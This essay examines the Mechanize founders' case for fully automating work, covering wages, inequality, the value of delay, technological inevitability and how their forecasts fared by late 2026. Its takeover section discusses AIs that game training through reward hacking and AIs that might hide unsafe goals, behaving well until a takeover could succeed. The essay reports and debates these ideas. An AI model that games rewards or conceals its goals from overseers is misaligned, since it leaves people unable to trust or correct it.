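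AI research may be an exception, because AI that improves AI could speed up its own progress. Erdil and Barnett thought this acceleration would probably stall, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and having more ideas doesn't produce more chips. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why companies might automate AI research early anyway. AI researchers are expensive, their work tolerates many failed attempts, few regulations stand in the way, and the companies have detailed records of how their own staff do the job. The reply adds that governments in an arms race would care more about automating research on AI, chips and weapons than about which use of AI adds most to the economy.

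Since then, AI research has become partly automated, as the reply expected. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI could already automate a major component of AI research and was speeding up the people who do it. He cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the longest tasks models could complete half the time had grown from about 30 seconds of human work in 2022 to about 12 hours by 2026. But in October 2026, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. Erdil and Barnett's argument was mainly about automating the whole job, so partial automation has not refuted it.

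Most of the money may come from automating ordinary work, and most of the danger from automating AI research. Critics of Mechanize worry about the danger, and a company that trains models to program contributes to both kinds of automation.

### Living without wages

The founders don't claim that wages will stay high. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) estimated a one in three chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they would do so within 100 years.

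In a competitive market, workers earn roughly what one more worker would add to output. Barnett starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and machines, and A is the level of technology. The wage is then a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, wages fall by 60% when AI multiplies the workforce by ten and capital stays the same. If capital also grows tenfold, wages don't change.

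But people can't make more land. If b is only 0.3 and land accounts for the remaining 0.1, wages fall by about a fifth even when labour and capital both grow tenfold. Technology would have to improve by 26% to make up for this. Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for many years after AI can do every job, but not forever, because invention has physical limits.

Barnett agrees with the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning some work where they fall least far behind AI. But he points out that this only guarantees people some work, and the pay could still be too low to buy food.

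The founders answer that people can live on other income, as Besiroglu had already told reporters at the launch. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compared the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. After full automation, AI would replace the migrants and all of humanity would live like the citizens. They calculated that if US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Barnett told a reporter, quoted by Tech Newsday, that if society becomes much wealthier, that "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs."

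Anthony Aguirre expected the opposite, calling the automation of most labour "a huge loss for most humans" in a post that thezvi reproduced. He said that this loss and the danger of runaway AI were "inextricably linked". The post doesn't explain why most people would lose, but later work on inequality suggests one reason. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, one of Mechanize's investors, argue that saving by the rich has tended to limit itself because capital needs labour. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns less and workers earn more. If robots can swing the hammers, this limit disappears, and people who start out with more capital can keep pulling ahead.

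Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that people may go on paying for some human work, such as live concerts, even when robots can play just as well. Inequality alone also doesn't mean that most people lose, because someone who receives even a tiny share of a vastly richer economy could live better than today.

Jan Kulveit questions whether people would be able to insist on continued support. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of influence that follows when institutions stop needing people, and it doesn't require any AI to rebel. Companies replace their staff, governments rely on taxes from AI firms instead of taxes on wages, and armies use machines instead of soldiers. Each step may look sensible, but eventually people can no longer gain leverage by going on strike. Leicht's *AI & Jobs* describes the view that groups often won their rights because they had the power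 to take them. On that view, the people who control the AI economy would have little reason to keep supporting everyone else.

The founders replied that the rich have never managed to abolish progressive taxes or large welfare programmes, and that countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare as they got richer. Much of this money goes to people who do little paid work, such as pensioners. This is a good answer to the claim that governments only look after people whose labour they need. But no country has tried this with almost everyone retired. Pensioners vote, and they live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to need one themselves.

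The comparison with Qatar has a similar problem. Qatar's citizens live well partly because the state serves them and not the migrants. So the comparison is only reassuring if people stay in control of the AI workforce. After listening to Besiroglu and Erdil on Patel's podcast, Zvi Mowshowitz thought they were happy to hand AIs control of nearly all real resources. If so, they may not see much wrong with the outcome Kulveit fears. The founders also described the risk of poverty as small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", which excludes most of the world's people.

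Kulveit also objected to the haste. Even if the founders are right about where automation could lead, people have a better chance of securing a share of the wealth while employers still need them. This is a reason to set up the taxes or shared ownership first, even if AI never tries to seize power.

### The risk of AI takeover

If AI did seize power, dividends and pensions would be worthless. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to critics who say their work will destroy the world. They chose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's central claim is that current training methods will produce AIs with alien goals, and that these AIs, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

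Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. They argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream. The founders call this a bad comparison because evolution acts only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, while training adjusts all of a model's weights directly. "You do get what you train for," they wrote. They think training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

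Reward hacking, a constant problem in Mechanize's business, complicates that claim, because the model learns something the lab didn't want. The founders accept that such cheating is a risk, but they treat it as a defect that engineers can find and fix.

The two sides also disagree about whether engineers will get enough chances to fix such things. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and that the methods then have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. The founders answer that there is a long stretch between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They say AIs will pass through a similar stage, and people will be able to correct problems as they appear, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

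S.K., whose comments appear in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replied that AIs may not attempt a takeover unless they know they can succeed. If so, people would see good behaviour until then whether or not the AIs' goals were safe. This weakens the founders' best evidence, but it isn't evidence that the goals are bad.

The founders answered this sort of suspicion with an analogy. A colleague who brings cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. However, people know from long experience with colleagues that poisoners are rare, and nobody yet has such experience with AIs more capable than people.

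Barnett and colleagues' essay takes its title from its charge that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions anyone could check before it is too late. A reader of the forum copy objected to the essay's insistence that only empirical evidence should count. The essay's charge also applies to the founders to some extent. If safe and unsafe AIs would behave alike until one of them could win, the founders' optimism is just as hard to test before that point.

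The essay makes a good case against near-certain doom, but does much less to show that the risk is below 10%, or below 1%. Many people who worry about AI think disaster is possible rather than certain, and a risk of a few per cent would be enough to change the case for hurrying.

### What does a delay cost?

The founders ended *Life after work* by promising to bring about their future "as soon as possible". They hope it will include cures for chronic diseases and a way to reverse ageing. If such cures are coming, anyone who dies shortly before they arrive loses a great deal.

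About 60 million people die every year, so a ten-year delay would see about 600 million deaths, equal to 7.5% of the 8 billion people now alive. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. If only people alive today count, a ten-year delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to less than 2.5%.

This version of the founders' case is generous because it assumes that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. If AI prevented only a third of them, a cut of 2.5 points would be enough to justify the delay. If the cures also had only an even chance of coming at all, 1.25 points would be enough.

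A delay also has to make AI safer, or people die for no benefit. The founders believe people make technology safe by building it, using it and fixing what goes wrong. On that view, ten years without building anything would teach people little. Their critics want to use the time to research safety and prepare institutions for a world that needs fewer workers.

Counting future people makes a much bigger difference, because extinction would prevent all later births, while a delay would only postpone the benefits of AI. The table shows how large a cut in extinction risk would justify a ten-year delay if each future life counts as much as a present one.

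| Future people counted | If AI would prevent all deaths | If AI would prevent a third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 8 billion | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
| 100 billion | 0.56 points | 0.19 points |
| 10 trillion | 0.006 points | 0.002 points |

Anyone who gives full weight to a hundred billion future people, roughly the number who have ever lived, should accept a ten-year delay even if it lowers the risk of an AI takeover by only one percentage point. Some people reject this because they think never being born harms nobody. Others would say that a world run by AIs could still contain minds whose lives matter, so a takeover might not mean losing the whole future.

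In a post on X, Jaime Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, considered whether he would wait 100 years to cut the risk that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%. "I would not personally take that deal," he wrote, because it would probably mean everyone he knew would die first. He would seriously consider waiting if it made the risk 100 times smaller. He also said he didn't think the world faced this choice.

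If only people now alive count, his refusal is easy to defend, because nearly all of them would die during those 100 years and a 14-point cut in risk is far too small to make up for that. If 100 billion future people also count, a cut of about 7.4 points would be enough, so the deal is worth taking. His exception for a hundredfold cut is harder to explain by counting lives, since it would lower the risk to 0.15%, less than one point below the 1% he had turned down.

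Mechanize can change the date only slightly. If it brings AI forward by about 18 hours for each year it operates, as the earlier rough estimate suggested, each year of its work would save about 120,000 lives on the most generous assumptions. Counting only people now alive, that benefit would offset an increase in extinction risk of up to 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 67,000. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so the founders and their critics have to argue about whether the whole industry should go faster.

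## If full automation is inevitable, does it matter who hastens it?

Who hastens full automation matters even if it is inevitable, because people can still change when it comes and how ready the world is for it. The Mechanize founders' case depends on the date being changeable as much as their critics' case does, since the company can't bring any cures forward otherwise.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers may hold the water up for a while, but it still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has five steps:

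1. Inventions appear soon after the knowledge and materials they depend on, whoever happens to be working at the time.
2. If a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, anyone who refuses it falls behind, so attempts to prevent it fail.
3. AI that can do whole jobs will eventually have that kind of advantage over AI that only helps people do them.
4. Full automation will therefore come, whatever anyone decides.
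5. The only choice left is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. It will do far more good than harm, so people should hasten it.

### Do inventions arrive on their own?

The founders' best examples are inventions that two people made at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 such cases in 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), and noted that people had repeatedly discovered the pattern itself.

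Lists like Merton's show that duplicate discoveries happen, but not how often, because they leave out everything that only one person found. Clancy collects estimates of the rate in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, that implies a rate of about 2.5% per project. A study of structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure they work out, found a rate of 2.9%. Only about 0.02% of US patents involved a dispute over who invented something first.

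If the chance that someone else makes a typical discovery is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%. Important discoveries attract far more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the broad structure of human knowledge is robust, but its finer details could have turned out differently.

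Full automation looks inevitable. Its value is obvious, and many companies are spending heavily to get there, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. How people build it, and which safeguards they invent first, could more easily vary. Soviet and American mathematicians, for example, had little contact during the Cold War, and their work went in different directions. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. In *Are technologies inevitable*, Clancy makes a case that small changes in history could send technology down very different routes, but thinks the strongest version goes too far, because the laws of nature are the same on every route and inventors can look ahead.

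Kevin Kelly, who leans towards seeing technological progress as inevitable, admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving it convincingly would require running history more than once. The nearest thing to a second run is a society that developed in isolation. The founders point to the Aztecs, who, like the Spanish, had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency and a standing army. They also list the wheel among the things distant civilisations invented independently.

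The wheel is an awkward example because, as Drago points out in *Technocalvinism*, the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, although the Maya built a nearly straight road more than 60 miles long. So a society can leave an idea unused for centuries, even when it would save a great deal of work. But the Aztecs had no rivals with carts, while the founders can fairly say that companies and countries developing AI do have rivals. Their argument therefore depends more on competition than on invention.

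### Can people refuse a useful technology?

The founders first claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They later defend the narrower claim that bans fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects to the switch, but the narrower claim is more plausible and would be enough to support the founders' conclusion about AI.

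Nuclear weapons are their main example. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Yet only nine countries have them today, stockpiles are much smaller than at their Cold War peak, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. People failed to prevent nuclear weapons but have had a good deal of control over who has them and how they are used.

The founders also cite the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. This is a good warning about trying to restrict anything people can copy for free, including a leaked AI model. It applies less well to training a new model, which takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

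Critics of this determinism can point to technologies that people have held back, such as nuclear power, which the United States has regulated heavily. The founders answer that holding it back was easy because coal, gas and oil do the same job at a similar price. That is a fair distinction, but people can also create substitutes. Drago notes that governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete, and that it now does.

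Drago hopes for something similar in AI, with tools that make workers so productive that companies have less reason to replace them. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building such tools, so both sides have a commercial interest.) The founders reply that someone cleaning a room with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. In the long run this seems right for most work, because employing a person who adds nothing to what the machine can do only adds cost. Drago's case is better for the next few years, though it relied partly on AI agents being unreliable in 2025, and they have improved a lot since.

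Human cloning is harder to explain away, and the founders admit that it appears to be a genuine counterexample. They say it is weak evidence because a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. Cloning does show that people can leave a feasible technology alone for a generation, though not that they could resist one with immediate benefits. Many critics of Mechanize would welcome a delay of that length.

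Biological weapons are a closer test, because a country could use them quickly. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. So a great power can renounce a dangerous weapon without losing to a rival that keeps it, but a ban without inspections makes cheating more likely. The founders could argue that the United States gave up little because it still had nuclear weapons.

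Drago objects that this way of sorting cases can never be proven wrong, because the founders can always say that a technology people refused must not have offered a decisive advantage. That objection would be fair if the founders judged the advantage only in hindsight. But anyone could have predicted that cloning would pay off slowly and that gas could replace nuclear power. By the same test, AI that does every job looks very hard to refuse permanently.

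However, a country that abstains falls behind only if its rivals go ahead. If all the leading countries slowed down together and could check on one another, none of them would fall behind. This may be very difficult to arrange, but the founders' examples are mostly of countries acting alone or of bans that nobody could enforce. They show that joint restraint is hard, but not that it is impossible.

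### What "inevitable" leaves open

Calling something inevitable can mean that it will happen, that it will happen at a particular time, or that it will happen in a particular way. Everyone will die, for example, but doctors can postpone a death and make it less painful, and a murderer is still guilty even though the victim would have died eventually.

The founders' evidence is mostly about whether a technology will arrive rather than when. An invention with a 10% chance of appearing each year is almost certain to appear within 50 years, but the average wait is ten years. In the founders' own example from AI, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That gap of about two years is short by the standards of the history of technology, but it is a long time for a government trying to write its first laws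 on AI.

Barnett and colleagues also accept that the date can move, writing in the same essay that delaying a transformative technology or regulating its use "may be possible", even if giving it up entirely is not. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, Barnett wrote that society tends to regulate technologies too heavily and would probably do the same to AI. He could only worry about this if he thought people had considerable power over how a technology develops, even if they sometimes use it badly.

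Even when a change is inevitable, how it happens can matter as much as when. The blog post *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technological determinist, uses the end of the British Empire as an example. Britain was too small to run distant colonies forever, so their independence was inevitable. Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully, but when India became independent in 1947, millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

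One of the main open questions about automation is who gets the gains. *Human agency at stake*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer senyakk, agrees with the founders that automation is inevitable but says the distribution of its consequences is not, because that depends on who owns and controls the machines. Even the taxes and pensions the founders are counting on depend on people choosing them.

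### The founders can't have it both ways

The founders' essay ends by asking readers whether they want to "help accelerate the inevitable" and telling them that Mechanize is hiring. Drago replies that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable don't need to do anything about it. That doesn't follow, because someone can be sure that full automation will happen and still want it to happen sooner. But the advertisement makes sense only if the new engineers can speed it up.

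The founders can't consistently take credit for the benefits of automation while using its inevitability to excuse the harms. If Mechanize makes automation come sooner, it brings forward the lost jobs and any danger from AI along with the cures and the wealth. If it makes no difference to the timing, it does no harm, but it also does no good, so it can't claim to be saving lives.

Their best reply is that an earlier date changes the benefits more than the harms. Suppose AI would take a programmer's job in 2036, and Mechanize brings this forward to 2035. The company has cost the programmer a year's wages. But if AI also cures a fatal disease a year sooner, someone who would have died of it in 2035 may live for decades. On this view, inevitability gives the argument some support, because it limits the harm of hastening automation to the difference that an earlier date makes.

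Barnett (2026) applies similar reasoning to the distant future in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. Barnett argues that people who want to delay AI for the sake of later generations must show that the delay would permanently improve the course of history. If it only postpones the same handover to AI, its other effects will fade over time, but the loss of the people who died waiting will be permanent.

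This reply assumes that the date of full automation has little effect on the chance of irreversible harm. If losing a year of preparation makes an AI takeover more likely, or lets a small group seize lasting power, the extra harm could be permanent. Barnett accepts the principle, and would delay AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one point. But Barnett, like the other founders, thinks AI becomes safe mainly through use, and so doesn't expect a real delay to cut the risk by anything like ten points.

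In a comment on Barnett's essay, a forum member called titotal pointed out that learning by use is harder when change is very fast. Aeroplanes became safer over decades, and investigators had time to study each crash before the next model flew. Some harms of speed would also fall on people alive now. *What if the actions that benefits billions of people alive today*, another reply, mentions mass unemployment, concentrated power and governments that can't react in time. In the programmer's case, a year's notice might determine whether a state income is available when the job is lost.

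So the founders can be consistent, but then their case depends on an estimate of how much risk a faster pace adds. They can't get that estimate from knowing that automation will come eventually.

### Is it an excuse that someone else would do it?

On LessWrong, a forum where many people in the AI safety community write, one commenter accused the founders of claiming that everything was determined in order to escape their moral obligations. Another thought the essay showed how clever people talk themselves into believing they are heroes. Others dismissed this as a personal attack.

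The accusation is about motives, which outsiders can't check, and a self-serving argument may still be sound. It also only partly fits the founders, who say that automating all work will be good. People who believe that don't need an excuse. But the founders spend most of the essay arguing that automation can't be stopped, and only a few paragraphs on why nobody should want to stop it, so readers could easily take the inevitability argument as a defence against blame.

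Schneider, in *Shells and peripherals*, quotes the historian Leo Marx, who wrote in 2010 that technology as such "makes nothing happen". Marx thought that treating it as a force with a will of its own relieves citizens of difficult decisions. Drago makes the point about individuals, comparing "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". That comparison is harsh, because people who use the second excuse have usually done something plainly wrong, and whether Mechanize does wrong is disputed. But even if competition explains why somebody will build a thing, it doesn't oblige any particular person to build it, and the founders already had good jobs at Epoch.

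The excuse is more persuasive to people who judge acts only by their results. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle may be right that another thief would have taken it an hour later, in which case he has deprived the owner of only an hour's use. Most people would still want him to give it back, because they hold people responsible for what they do as well as for how the world turns out.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more zeal. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores each person's special responsibility for their own actions, and the damage people do to themselves when they act against their deepest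 commitments.

Even someone who thinks George should take the job can't use his case to defend Mechanize. George has an excuse because he would work more slowly than his replacement, whereas the founders set out to automate work faster than others would. To the extent that they succeed, no one else would have done the same thing at the same time. If the difference is less than a day a year, as the earlier rough estimate suggests, they deserve only a small share of the blame for any harm and of the credit for any cure.

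*Water Above the Ocean* accepts that speeding up automation may be worth the risk, but says the founders should argue for that openly instead of posing as "innocent agents of gravity". Barnett made that argument at length in January 2026, and readers can test it against evidence about medicine, safety and how quickly institutions adapt.

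## How have the founders' forecasts held up?

So far, the founders' forecasts have been either right or too cautious about how fast AI would improve. Their most important forecast, that AI would not be able to do every remote job until the 2040s, can't be judged yet. Erdil has since brought his long-range estimate forward by about five years, and he now sees a real chance of much faster change before 2030.

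### Why the dates matter

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the case for Mechanize depended mainly on how soon superintelligence arrives. In his view, hastening automation mostly brings benefits sooner if superintelligence is decades away, but leaves people less time to prepare if it is near. For example, losing a year would matter much more to a country with two years to rewrite its tax system than to one with 20. Mowshowitz added that if superintelligence is near, a company would have to choose its projects very carefully, so that it helped with everyday tasks while doing almost nothing to bring superintelligence closer.

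In April 2025 Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu when AI would be able to replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045, meaning AI that could do "literally everything" a person can do remotely. Besiroglu suggested taking about five years, or 20%, off Erdil's dates, which gives about 2040. Mowshowitz's post treats 2045 as their date for superintelligence, but neither gave a year for that, and Besiroglu said superintelligence wasn't a very useful concept.

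The third founder, Barnett, expected change much sooner. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast episode from March 2025, he and Erdil discussed when AI would transform the economy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a forum post whose writer had not listened to the episode, gives Barnett's forecast as 10–15 years and Erdil's as 30–35 or more. If those figures are right, the founders started the company without agreeing on the timelines that Mowshowitz thought could justify it.

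### The 2025 predictions

Besiroglu explained the long wait with a rough calculation. Over the previous ten years, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold nine or ten times. AI had gained about one big new ability for every three of those increases, starting with complex games such as Go, then language, then reasoning and programming. A remote worker might need several more abilities, such as keeping track of very long projects, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as well as people do. If three were missing, the old rate would imply nine more tenfold increases. Besiroglu thought there was room for only three or four before data centres and power stations took up a large share of the world's output.

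Mowshowitz objected that developers were also getting more out of the same computing power, so new abilities didn't have to wait for more chips.

The table compares the main claims from the interview with the situation in late 2026. "Too slow" means AI improved faster than the claim implied. None of the claims has turned out too fast.

| Claim in April 2025 | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
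| AI will probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 (Erdil) | Agents can use ordinary websites | Borne out |
| AI is "very far" from playing an unfamiliar new video game (Erdil) | Erdil expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027 | Probably too slow |
| Reasoning models show no originality in mathematics (both) | Models solve famous open problems | Too slow |
| The solution to agency might look simple in three to five years (Besiroglu) | Agents do long programming tasks but not most whole jobs | Not yet decidable |
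| AI research is harder to automate than people think (both) | AI does part of the work | Not yet decidable |
| Computing power has room for three or four more tenfold increases (Besiroglu) | At the old pace, they would last until 2028 or 2029 | Not yet decidable |
| OpenAI has about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue (Besiroglu) | The claim has no deadline | Not yet decidable |
| AI will do every remote job around 2045 (Erdil) or 2040 (Besiroglu) | AI can't do this yet | Not yet decidable |

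The founders' revenue forecast was weaker in the transcript than in Mowshowitz's review. Mowshowitz wrote that they expected AI to "likely soon" earn $100 billion a year. Besiroglu did call this "pretty likely", but then put the chance at only 40% and didn't say when. He also said that $100 billion wouldn't change his view of AI much, though $500 billion would. Erdil pointed out that people pay trillions of dollars for oil.

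Flight booking was an easy test of Erdil's forecasting. Patel had asked how impressive it would be if AI could book flights by the end of 2026, and Erdil replied that it would probably happen a year earlier. Mowshowitz said he had already seen Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, do it. Nobody defined what booking a flight "properly" would involve, so this success is weak evidence of Erdil's skill.

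Erdil was more interested in the limits of this ability. An AI that can book flights still can't replace a travel agent, because booking flights is a small part of the job. He thought people with shorter timelines mistook doing part of the work for doing all of it when they considered most jobs.

Mowshowitz replied that AI doesn't have to do a whole job to put people out of work. If it does 90% of what ten travel agents do, one can do the rest, and the agency can lay off the other nine or sell twice as many holidays with two. So people could need new sources of income long before AI can do "literally everything", and a forecast of 2045 may make the problem look further away than it is.

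### Can AI play a game it has never seen?

When Patel asked what would change their minds, Besiroglu suggested testing whether an AI could download an arbitrary game from Steam, an online shop for computer games, and play it to the end. The game would have to be new enough that the AI couldn't have learned from guides or earlier versions. Passing would be a "substantial update", because the AI would have to combine vision, reasoning and planning over many hours in a setting nobody had prepared it for.

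Erdil thought AI was very far from this. His example was Anthropic's model Claude playing the 1990s game Pokémon Red. Claude could explain how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played. Mowshowitz thought AI was not that far from playing an unseen turn-based game, though real-time games might take a bit longer.

Progress on turn-based games has since been very fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, so a player must work out the goal as well as how to reach it. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By November, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%.

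AI has also started to finish large commercial games. In December, researchers led by Weihao Tan in Singapore released Lumine 2, an agent that sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that it finished the game's main story in that time. An average player takes about 27.3 hours. The researchers had trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. But Kaneko (2026) notes in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる* that its performance varies a lot between games and it can be rather clumsy.

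This run doesn't meet Besiroglu's conditions because Cyberpunk 2077 came out in 2020 and many guides to it are online. GPT-6 Astra's completion of Portal, a puzzle game from 2007, doesn't meet them either, for the same reason. The model also had help that a human player wouldn't get. According to tbreak, the set-up gave it its coordinates and paused the game while it thought, which stretched about two hours of play to almost 24.

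AI models can still do badly even at familiar games. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*, reports on a study in which several models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, played the card game Slay the Spire at its highest difficulty and struggled in the second half because they played too safely. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) said that its agent SIMA 2 played several complex 3D games much as people do, but still described a "truly general gaming agent" as something for the future.

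Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, has proposed a test much like Besiroglu's. An AI would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in roughly the time a person would need. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* calls this a tall order. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, Togelius and colleagues argue that most of AI's famous victories came from systems tuned to a single game, and that AI still struggles with games it has never seen.

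Erdil was right that this was hard, but probably wrong about how long it would take. In November 2026 he predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam. If that happens, what he called "very far" off will have taken less than three years.

### Mathematics and agents

Erdil also had doubts about AI's ability in mathematics, which looked like its greatest strength. In April 2025, models could already solve problems that most undergraduates couldn't, but he thought they did this largely by knowing more than any person, for example by remembering an obscure theorem from 1850. He said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting. When Patel objected that such models had existed for only six months, Besiroglu answered that six months was a long time, given how much mathematics they had already produced.

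Patel (2026) pointed out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that by November 2026, GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million per solution. A model can't look up a proof that nobody has found, so Erdil's explanation no longer covers what the best models do. He and Besiroglu were describing the models of the time rather than making a dated forecast, but they used those models' limits as evidence that AI research would be hard to automate.

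One of their broader ideas has held up well. They expected AI to improve fastest at things people find difficult, such as advanced mathematics, and slowest at things people find easy, such as moving around or pursuing a goal in a messy environment. They reasoned that the easy abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the ability to do algebra has had hardly any time to evolve. Patel, who has come to expect superintelligence much sooner than they did, complained that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". A model that is brilliant at some tasks and useless at others is close to what they predicted.

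The idea also lets its supporters dismiss any new success as one more thing that only looked hard. Besiroglu avoided this risk by naming a test in advance.

Besiroglu was more tentative than Mowshowitz's review suggests about agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without help. Besiroglu said only that agency "might be easy", meaning that the solution could look simple in "five years or three years time or whatever". Reaching that point could still take years of work on training methods and hardware. Erdil thought it very possible that the methods behind reasoning models wouldn't work well for agency.

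Patel had challenged them with measurements by METR, which showed that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Jack Clark cited a rise in METR's figures from 30 seconds to 12 hours in roughly four years, which is about ten and a half doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that rise would have taken about six years.

Erdil objected that METR's tasks are compact and clearly scored, while a real programmer gets vague instructions and a huge existing codebase. That objection still applies, since a model that completes half of a set of 12-hour tasks may be of little use to an employer who can't say exactly what the task is. But models have improved at these tasks faster than the trend Patel quoted, and Besiroglu's loose deadline falls between April 2028 and April 2030.

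### What Erdil thinks now

On 27 November 2026, Erdil returned to Patel's podcast to debate Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting that superintelligence is close. By then Erdil was working at Google DeepMind, so at least two of Mechanize's three founders had gone to Google. In his summary of the episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that the two agreed on much more than he had expected.

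They disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that it soon surpasses every human expert. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate of the chance of this happening before 2029 as around 20%, and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10–20% for the next three years, a slightly lower estimate for a slightly longer period. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

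In April 2025, Erdil expected the automation of remote work alone to be about 20 years away. Only 19 months later, he gave a date about 13 years away. If the new date also covers physical jobs, which are harder to automate, his view has changed by more than the five years between the two dates.

His expectations about robots have changed too. In 2025 he complained that he couldn't ask Claude to pick up a cup. He now expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

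Erdil has also become more interested in planning. In 2025 he argued that detailed plans for explosive growth would soon be obsolete, and that good institutions would be more useful. In the 2026 debate, he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needed a sensible plan, and that hostility towards China could hinder a treaty. Erdil still thought it was too early to pause AI development.

His doubt that AI research can speed itself up without much more computing power has changed least. In the scenario he doubts, AIs with a fixed stock of chips keep designing better AIs until ten years of progress takes six months.

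In 2025 Besiroglu gave several reasons to think chips would limit this cycle. AI software began to improve faster at about the same time as computing power did. Most of the important discoveries came from labs with a lot of chips, and many of those discoveries were about how to use chips better. Patel answered by citing a survey by Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers guessed that they would still make a third as much progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. Erdil replied that a researcher with few chips can still learn from others who have many, and that nobody has tested such a cut on a whole industry.

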